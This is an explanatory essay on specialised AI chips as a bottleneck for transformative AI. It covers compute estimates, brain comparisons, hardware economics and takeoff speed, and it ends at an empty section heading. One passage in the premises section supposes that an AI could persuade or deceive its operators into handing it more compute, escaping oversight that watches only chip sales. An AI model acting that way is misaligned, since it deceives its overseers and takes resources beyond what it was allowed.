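# Specialised Chips as a Bottleneck for Transformative AI, and What That Means for the Speed of Capability Jumps

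## The argument that scarce chips would slow AI down

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, and factories need years to greatly increase production of those chips. Some people conclude that AI cannot suddenly become far more powerful, because whatever researchers discover, they will have to wait for the hardware, and everyone else will have time to see what is coming. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will soon run into limits, including computing power, and that those limits lower the risk and give people longer to adapt.

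Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, makes a narrower and more recent version of the argument in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once little is left to take, their growth will depend on total chip production, which could slow improvements in their models' capabilities.

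People care about the delay because they hope to use the extra time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a slower transition would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and to adapt. Whether chips will cause such a delay depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Terms

In AI, "compute" means computing power. It can refer to a stock of chips or to the number of operations they perform. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed each second.

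An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Most AI calculations can run in parallel. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, explains that accelerators are particularly efficient at this parallel work and far outperform ordinary processors (CPUs).

Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares each chip's peak speed with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

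An H100 running at peak speed for a day would perform nearly 10^20 FLOP, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main phase of training reaches only 15 to 35% of the peak.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many writers in this debate prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define by its abilities rather than by its consequences. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

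Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast (months, say) or slow (many years). Writers choose different start and end points, so two people who both predict "a one-year takeoff" may be predicting different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson mostly measures an earlier stretch, from AI that falls short of humans but already has a huge impact to human-level AI.

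A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than the recent trend would give in the same time. For example, if the length of the tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every six months, a 32-fold increase within six months would be a capability jump, whereas the same increase over two and a half years would continue the trend.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, however plentiful the other inputs are. A bakery whose only oven is full can't bake more bread by buying more flour. As chip supply grows, the bottleneck may shift to energy, memory or the connections between chips, according to a Stanford course page on the AI economy. A bottleneck also need not be physical. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the constraint is the hardest problems AI has to solve, which would limit its economic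 effect even if chips were plentiful.

### What developers do with their chips

A shortage of chips has different effects depending on what the chips are for.

Training compute is the computation used to create a model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A developer that cannot get that many chips has to train a smaller model, train for longer, or wait.

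Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after it has been trained. A shortage of it limits how many copies of a model can work at the same time, so a model good enough to transform the economy might fail to do so because too few copies could run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

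Raw chip counts are a poor guide to this limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Developers use experiment compute to try out methods in smaller training runs before a big one, and many of these trials lead nowhere. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting that used to take up researchers' time, but every experiment still needs chips. When chips are short, researchers test fewer ideas, and the search for better algorithms slows down.

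Outsiders tend to underrate this last use. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the actual operations.

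The same chips can often serve more than one purpose, so a developer has some choice about which work to cut back in a shortage. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It could have trained a much larger model by serving fewer customers, but it would have lost revenue.

### Limits on level and limits on rate

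"Chips limit AI" can mean that AI will never pass some level of ability, or that it can only improve at a certain speed. These are very different claims, and people conflate them.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that software, chip technology and chip production will each eventually plateau, and that progress may slow well before then. But the plateau may be a long way off. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software improvements alone could increase effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times.

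A shortage of chips would delay a large AI project rather than rule it out. If the world can only triple its stock of chips each year, a project that needs 27 times today's stock has to wait three years. So even if the argument that scarce chips would slow AI down is entirely sound, it shows only that AI will keep some sort of pace with chip supply, which is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, counting chips sold but not yet installed.

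### The argument in five premises

The full argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI needs a great deal of compute.
2. Only specialised chips supply that compute at a workable cost, and their production grows slowly.
3. Little spare capacity is waiting for someone to use it.
4. Better software cannot make up the difference.
5. An AI cannot get much more compute by its own efforts.

Therefore, capability can grow little faster than chip supply.

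"Slowly" here means more slowly than a developer would want after a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why a wait is likely. Developers once needed to rent only small amounts of compute, but to go further now they need new data centres and more factory capacity, which take a long time to build.

A developer's compute equals the world's stock of compute multiplied by the developer's share of it. The developer's compute can therefore grow faster than the world's stock only while its share is rising, and that share cannot exceed 100%. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their joint share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

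After that, the companies could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. But it does not expect growth in computing power to stop, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

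The argument's premises depend on one another. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that chip manufacturing will provide more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's median guess for the compute needed to train AGI using 2020 algorithms is also 10^36 FLOP. If both figures held, a single training run would use all the compute the factories could provide by 2034. But algorithms have improved since 2020, and each improvement reduces the compute needed. A large compute requirement and slow growth in chip supply are therefore not enough to show that scarce chips would slow AI down, unless algorithmic progress is also too slow to make up the shortfall.

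This argument depends on the unstated assumption that ability rises fairly smoothly with compute. If an important ability appeared abruptly once training runs passed a certain size, even slow, steady growth in the supply of chips could lead to a capability jump.

### What follows if a premise is false

If transformative AI needs little compute, most of the argument no longer applies, because the chips are already in people's homes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. His bar for "human-level" was the scientific inventiveness of the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate covers only running such a system, and training it could still take a lot of compute.

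Davidson's estimate of takeoff speed depends heavily on how much compute training requires. When he lowers the requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his model gives about a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 70% chance that it lasts less than three. Takeoff here means the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that can do all of them.

If ordinary computers could do the work of accelerators, the relevant stock of hardware would be far larger than analysts count. If chip factories could expand quickly, scarcity would delay AI only for as long as the expansion took. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* mentions that the supply of compute might jump because of an advance in computing technology or a sudden increase in funding. AI itself might also loosen the limit. Forethought describes AI systems designing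 better chips, and AI and robots building more of them. Chip supply would then grow faster as AI improved, though with longer lags than in software, and would no longer restrain AI progress much.

Spare capacity would have a more temporary effect. If a lot of hardware were already in place when the right software was developed (a hardware overhang), developers could run it on that hardware almost immediately, and capability would jump. Once they had used up the spare chips, growth in compute would again be limited by how fast factories could make more.

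If better software could replace hardware, growth in AI capability would no longer depend on chip supply. It might even accelerate on a fixed stock of chips as AI improved its own software, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Whether software could replace hardware depends heavily on experiments, since researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Economists can use this dependence to estimate a maximum speed. In one calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, working with today's compute, would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Compute would then be a bottleneck in the economist's sense, but progress would still be hard to keep up with.

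The premise about an AI's own efforts concerns who gets the chips that already exist. An AI might persuade or deceive the people and organisations that run it into giving it more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute were probably using less than half between them. One system could therefore end up with many times its original compute without any factory making an extra chip, and someone who watched only chip sales for signs of a capability jump would miss it.

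## How much computing power a transformative AI would need

The first premise, that transformative AI needs a great deal of compute, applies separately to inference, which takes a certain number of operations per second, and to training, which takes a fixed total. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture. Its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Training takes more compute because it consists of running the system repeatedly and adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, for example, played about 5 million games in training.

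A computer that can run a transformative AI may be far too small to train one. A developer with enough hardware to train one can run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends.

### Estimates from the human brain

The brain is the only system we know of that can do everything a human mind does, so people have long used it to guess how much compute such a system needs. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, in which he looked for an amount of compute that would be enough, rather than the minimum. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one other bridge. You can count its bricks to get a number that would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

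The method he trusts most counts the signals that brain cells send each other. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its connections with other neurons, called synapses. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, multiplies three quantities:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

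One FLOP is enough for a simple model of what a spike does to the neuron that receives it. The extra factor of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. With about 10^11 neurons, that again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He doubts that the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, would add much to the total, even if they matter a lot to how we think.

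Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. The first figure is roughly the peak speed of one H100 chip.

Other methods give a wide range of estimates, which is a reason for caution about this one. One method starts from the retina, whose function is easier to imitate than the rest of the brain's, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and his figure leads to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire need much more computation, and lead to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats these higher numbers as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Physics sets a looser upper limit. Erasing information takes a minimum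 amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, from which Anders Sandberg calculated that it can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second.

Many earlier authors also counted spikes and synapses, and got between 10^12 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Their agreement is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith points out, they would all be wrong if the basic approach is wrong. The estimates rise sharply if finer biological detail matters. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10^43 for one that tracks individual molecules. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he talked to may lean towards low estimates.

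### Could one gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes, whose 75% estimate for a single gaming PC appeared in the previous section, starts from Carlsmith's arithmetic but uses low values for almost every input. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he prefers 10^14 synapses, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike. That gives at most about 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10^13 for the card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090.

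Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Simulating neurons would be like simulating the calculator. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could write it for the chip directly, and Byrnes would reduce the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for that, though he admits he doesn't justify the number.

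On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the computing power a human-level AGI would need five years after AGI was first demonstrated. Byrnes thought this was too high by a factor of at least 3,000, and suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms.

The first AGI could use far more computing power than the optimised version Byrnes has in mind, and the first one may be what matters. Byrnes replies that people do much more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a startup could well find the important new method and get it to human level with whatever hardware it has.

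#### Memory

The more serious objection is that FLOP counts leave out memory. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data, however fast it is. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into this when he simulated a brain. Storing all the synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second. Byrnes first argued that this was plenty, because an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read 100 times a second. He corrected himself in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which wouldn't fit on the card. He still kept his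 headline probabilities, partly because he thinks that most of what a person knows isn't in use at any given moment.

Commenters on the post thought he was measuring the wrong thing. One pointed out that the brain's connections are sparse (most pairs of neurons have no link), whereas a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers. If you run a sparse network on the card by filling the gaps with zeros, it spends most of its time multiplying zeros. This commenter put the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s. If every operation needs a fresh byte from memory, a single card is too slow by a factor of 100.

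Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, counted 68 trillion connections at one byte each, or 68 terabytes. Forty-eight data-centre GPUs would have enough arithmetic speed but could hold only about 5% of that data, so holding all of it would take roughly a thousand. Jacob Cannell, who had read a draft, also arrived at about a thousand GPUs because of memory limits, but for training an AGI.

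Byrnes doesn't think a program has to copy the brain connection by connection. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a brain that uses the same fact in a thousand calculations may need to store it in a thousand synapses, while a chip can store it once. In his best example, the visual cortex, each small patch has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas an image-recognition network can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

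The dispute is about whether the algorithm itself needs 10^14 connections or only biology does, and nobody can settle that without knowing the algorithm. The answer greatly affects whether there would be enough chips. A single system that needed a thousand GPUs would be easy to supply, since many companies own more. But if every copy needed its own thousand, the world's entire stock at the end of 2025 could have run only about 20,000 copies. Copies of a language model avoid this problem because many conversations can share one set of stored parameters. Copies that each went on learning from their own experience, as people do, might not be able to share parameters.

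### A future method that needs few chips

Byrnes departs even further from the mainstream on how much computation it would take to create an AGI. Raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, suggested that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different.

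Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, bases his scenario on the lower ratio. He guesses that some future method will train and run human-level AGI on about one consumer gaming card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022.

His main evidence is the human cortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats the same basic unit about 100 million times. Its design has to fit in our small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. So, he argues, a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, and AI researchers haven't found it yet. Today's relationship between compute and performance is a poor guide to how much compute that algorithm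 would need, because the relationship already differs between existing types of neural network.

Byrnes thinks that once such a method could do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two years of elapsed time. He expects that chips would hardly slow this down, because tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to train a superintelligence from scratch.

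He also expects each training run to take only a couple of weeks, which is hard to reconcile with using a single card. Twenty years of running at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 24 years at peak speed. Finishing in two weeks would take about 600 cards, or an algorithm that needs far less compute than his upper bound, which he calls very conservative. A small company could still afford 600 gaming cards.

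Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable method by noting that some simple and profitable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived surprisingly late. I find this a fair answer to the claim that such a discovery can't happen, but it gives no reason to expect one soon, and Byrnes himself put AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away.

A deeper objection is that a newborn's brain isn't a blank slate. Evolution tested brains over millions of lifetimes, and if that process tuned the learning algorithm in intricate ways, creating a human mind took far more computation than a single childhood does. Byrnes thinks a small team could reproduce whatever tuning matters by trial and error, and his argument that training would take little computing power depends heavily on this.

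He also predicts that language models will never scale to superintelligence. But the question of compute doesn't depend on that prediction, since a method that needs little compute could exist even if language models do scale that far.

### What present systems use

Language models learn in two main stages: pretraining, which gives a model its basic grasp of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The compute totals researchers publish are meant to include both. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pretraining plus the fine-tuning that follows.

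GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute on record, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 30% of peak speed would need about a year to perform that many operations. The previous record was held by Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

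| Measure of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models since 2010 | about 4.3-fold | Our World in Data |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | about 5-fold (90% interval: 4 to 6) | Epoch AI |

GPT-6 Astra came more than a year after Grok 4 but used less than twice as much compute, which is well below either trend. Growth may have slowed, but a twofold difference between two estimates is weak evidence of that. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, and outsiders often have to infer the rest from what they know about the hardware.

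Growth in training compute may also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

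More compute doesn't always mean a better model. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people overestimate how much compute the company's models take. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN says the figure includes reinforcement learning and worries about what it means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, some models near the frontier apparently took less than a ninth of the compute that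 GPT-6 Astra did.

All these figures cover only the final training run, but developers spend more on experiments. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. So the first transformative AI may take much more compute to create than the second.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

The compute an agent uses while it works is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish the size of their models. The following example uses round, illustrative numbers.

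1. A cluster has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Running a model uses 10% of that speed, so the cluster performs 10^19 useful FLOP/s.
2. The model has 200 billion active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses to produce a given token (a word or piece of a word). Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP.
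3. Dividing 10^19 by 4 × 10^11 gives 25 million tokens per second.
4. If each copy of the model writes 10 tokens per second, the cluster runs 2.5 million copies at once, or 25 per chip.

(These "copies" are separate streams of text. Many of them share the same stored parameters.)

I assumed the chips would run at only 10% of peak speed because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Training uses them more efficiently. At 30% of peak speed, the same cluster would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, around half the estimate for Grok 4, so it's a realistic size for training a frontier model. The number of copies is so high because training processes an enormous amount of data in a few months, and hardware that can do that can also produce an enormous amount of text.

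The number of copies depends on the inputs, but no plausible change reduces it to just a few. With ten times as many active parameters, the cluster runs 250,000 copies instead of 2.5 million. Long documents reduce the number further, because each stream needs its own working memory.

The speed at which a model produces text is an imperfect measure of how much work it can do. Ten tokens per second is about three times as fast as people speak, and a model can work around the clock. But it may spend thousands of tokens reasoning about something that a person sees at once, or try a task several times before it succeeds.

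*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI reached the estimate given earlier of how many agents the memory shipped through 2027 could run. Li and Bye use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, to work out how many chips manufacturers could build. They conclude that agents could easily work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States do today, though delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity.

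So much capacity would be unlikely to go unused. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a developer that ran millions of copies for its own research would probably have to take that capacity away from its customers.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. If he's right, a developer couldn't make up for an inadequate model by running a million copies of it, and would still need enough compute to create a better one.

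### What the gap means for the first premise

The table below compares the brain with present systems. For the brain, the computation needed to "create" a mind is the total it performs over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds.

| | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Creating it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Brain, Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Language model | 4 × 10^12 (illustrative) | under 10^26 (most 2026 Claude models) to 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra) |

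The language model in the example needs 250 times less compute to run than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but creating GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1,000 times as much compute as a brain would use over a human lifetime at that figure.

If the brain-based estimates are roughly right, it is physically possible to create a mind as capable as ours with less than 10^27 FLOP. But the estimates don't provide a method for doing so, and they exclude whatever evolution contributed. Until someone finds a more efficient method, developers will need as much compute as the known methods require.

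The observed figures also don't show that 10^27 FLOP is enough. Present models are very capable, but they haven't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and Davidson's median guess for training AGI with 2020 algorithms was a billion times higher. If training compute grows five-fold per year, every extra factor of 1,000 in the requirement adds a little over four years, ignoring any improvement in algorithms.

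Whether a training run takes "a great deal" of computing power also depends on the comparison. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 39,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed. That's far more than a hobbyist could get, but it's only 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Training GPT-6 Astra in the same time would take less than 2% of that supply. A shortage of chips wouldn't stop a determined developer from creating a system of this size.

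The premise is stronger for running AI at the scale of an economy. At 25 copies per chip, 100 million copies need 4 million H100s, a fifth of that stock. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, the same 100 million copies would need at least 100 million H100s, five times as many as existed.

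## How far AI depends on specialised chips

Any computer with enough memory can run any AI model, given enough time. The second premise is therefore that ordinary processors would be so slow or expensive that only specialised chips are worth using. How far that is true depends on what "specialised" means. It may mean that a chip suits neural networks in general, that AI software works on only one maker's chips, or that a chip can run only one model.

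### What makes an accelerator fast

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer needs 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result. A CPU has a modest number of complex cores that are good at running long sequences of different instructions, whereas an accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that all perform the same operation at once.

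Growth in CPU speed on a single chain of instructions also slowed, from 52% a year in the 1980s to 3% by 2018, according to Peake in *AI Chip Architectures*. By then Google was using its first TPU, which ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU, with 80 times the energy efficiency.

Accelerators gain more speed by using shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, then 8, and sometimes 4, which leaves only 16 possible values. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers had taken most of these gains by 2025, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

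Getting data to a chip's arithmetic units has become harder than doing the arithmetic. A study of hardware trends copied on Longterm Wiki found that chips' computing speed doubles about every 2.3 years, but their memory speed doubles only every 4.1 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory to reduce the problem.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip has to read every active parameter to produce each token. Nvidia's B200 accelerator can read 8 terabytes per second. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored in one byte each, the B200 can read them all 80 times a second, so a single conversation gets at most 80 tokens per second. The arithmetic at that speed takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, well under 1% of what the chip can do. Operators get many more tokens per second from the same chip by serving many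 conversations together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every conversation. Training also needs fewer memory reads per token because, as Peake explains, thousands of tokens pass through the same parameters at once.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's own link gives an H100 seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the standard connection inside a server. The 72 linked chips in Nvidia's GB300 system have 20 terabytes of memory between them, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and benchmarks from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

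### A server CPU, a gaming card and two accelerators

The table compares a large server CPU, a top gaming card and two data-centre accelerators. The accelerators' memory figures come from SemiAnalysis, and most of the rest follow from the makers' specifications. The CPU's speed is a rough estimate based on its core count and clock rate.

| Chip | Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
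|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9965 (server CPU, 192 cores) | about 5 × 10^13 | terabytes, on separate modules | 0.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (accelerator, 2022) | 10^15 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (accelerator, 2024) | 2.3 × 10^15 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |

The H100 is about 20 times as fast as the CPU at arithmetic but only about 5 times as fast at reading memory. Someone running one copy of a model for personal use therefore loses less speed by using a CPU than the 20-fold difference in arithmetic suggests. The H100's full advantage appears in training and in serving many users at once.

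The gaming card has the lowest price per unit of computing speed. The CPU cost about $15,000 at launch, or roughly $300 for each 10^12 FLOP/s. The H100 cost $34,000, or $34 for each 10^12 FLOP/s. The RTX 5090 costs about $12 for each 10^12 FLOP/s, based on Epoch AI's upper price of $2,500. Buyers of accelerators also pay for memory and links between chips, and a gaming card has too little of either for the largest models.

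Frontier training on CPUs would be much more expensive, but conceivable. It would take 2 million of these CPUs to match the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s that could train GPT-6 Astra in about a year. The CPUs would cost $30 billion instead of $3.4 billion and draw about a gigawatt of power instead of 70 megawatts. This comparison favours the CPUs, because it assumes that engineers could link 2 million of them without losing efficiency. On the other hand, Intel's newest server CPUs include small matrix units, which narrow the gap in arithmetic speed. Switching to CPUs would do little to get round a shortage of factory capacity, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading accelerators, also makes AMD's server CPUs.

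### Why FLOP counts can mislead

On 16-bit numbers, the B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100. Advertised speeds can make it look nine times as fast, because the 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s that SemiAnalysis lists for the B200 is for 4-bit numbers. Steven Byrnes used a figure of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, which understates the card's speed because it leaves out the matrix units. Those units roughly double its speed on 16-bit numbers.

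US export rules account for number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This measure still leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has more memory and faster access to it, and its measured output is up to 1.9 times as high, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing VC. Counting high-bandwidth memory instead would miss chips like Groq's, which has its memory on the processor itself and uses no high-bandwidth memory, yet can move 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200.

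The gap between peak chip speed and measured performance is largest for whole systems. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a rack of GB300 chips achieved up to 65 times the performance of an H100 baseline when both used 8-bit numbers. The newer chip's peak speed in that format is less than three times the H100's, so most of the gain must come from memory, links and software. The Decoder reported that Nvidia had doubled its throughput on the same hardware through software improvements alone.

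So H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure of how much training the world's chips could do, but a worse measure of how many agents they could run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) offers an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### From common machines to a unique one

Byrnes describes hardware dependence as a continuum. Any algorithm can run on any computer, but it will run faster and use less energy on a chip designed for it. An AI at one end of the continuum runs well on widely available machines and would gain perhaps 10% from a custom chip. An AI at the other end runs a trillion times faster on a room-sized quantum computer that only one company knows how to build.

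An AI that needed such a machine would be easier to control, but Byrnes still thought it pretty far-fetched, if a little less so, to hope that governments could decide who ran it. Even if they could, they might have only a couple of years before someone reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered the hardware.

Today's models are much closer to the common end. An H100 does the arithmetic about 20 times as fast as a server CPU, which is a huge difference to a business but a small one on a scale that goes up to a trillion. In discussion with Byrnes, a commenter expected custom hardware to make transformative AI less than 10 times as fast as it would be on other big AI companies' chips. Byrnes said he didn't really know, but put the chance of an overwhelming speed-up from quantum computing at under 5%.

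If "specialised" only means "suited to neural networks", AI does depend on specialised chips, but the dependence is economic. The chips aren't limited to AI. Peake points out that the same Nvidia GPU that trains a language model can also render graphics and run scientific simulations.

### Moving a model between makers

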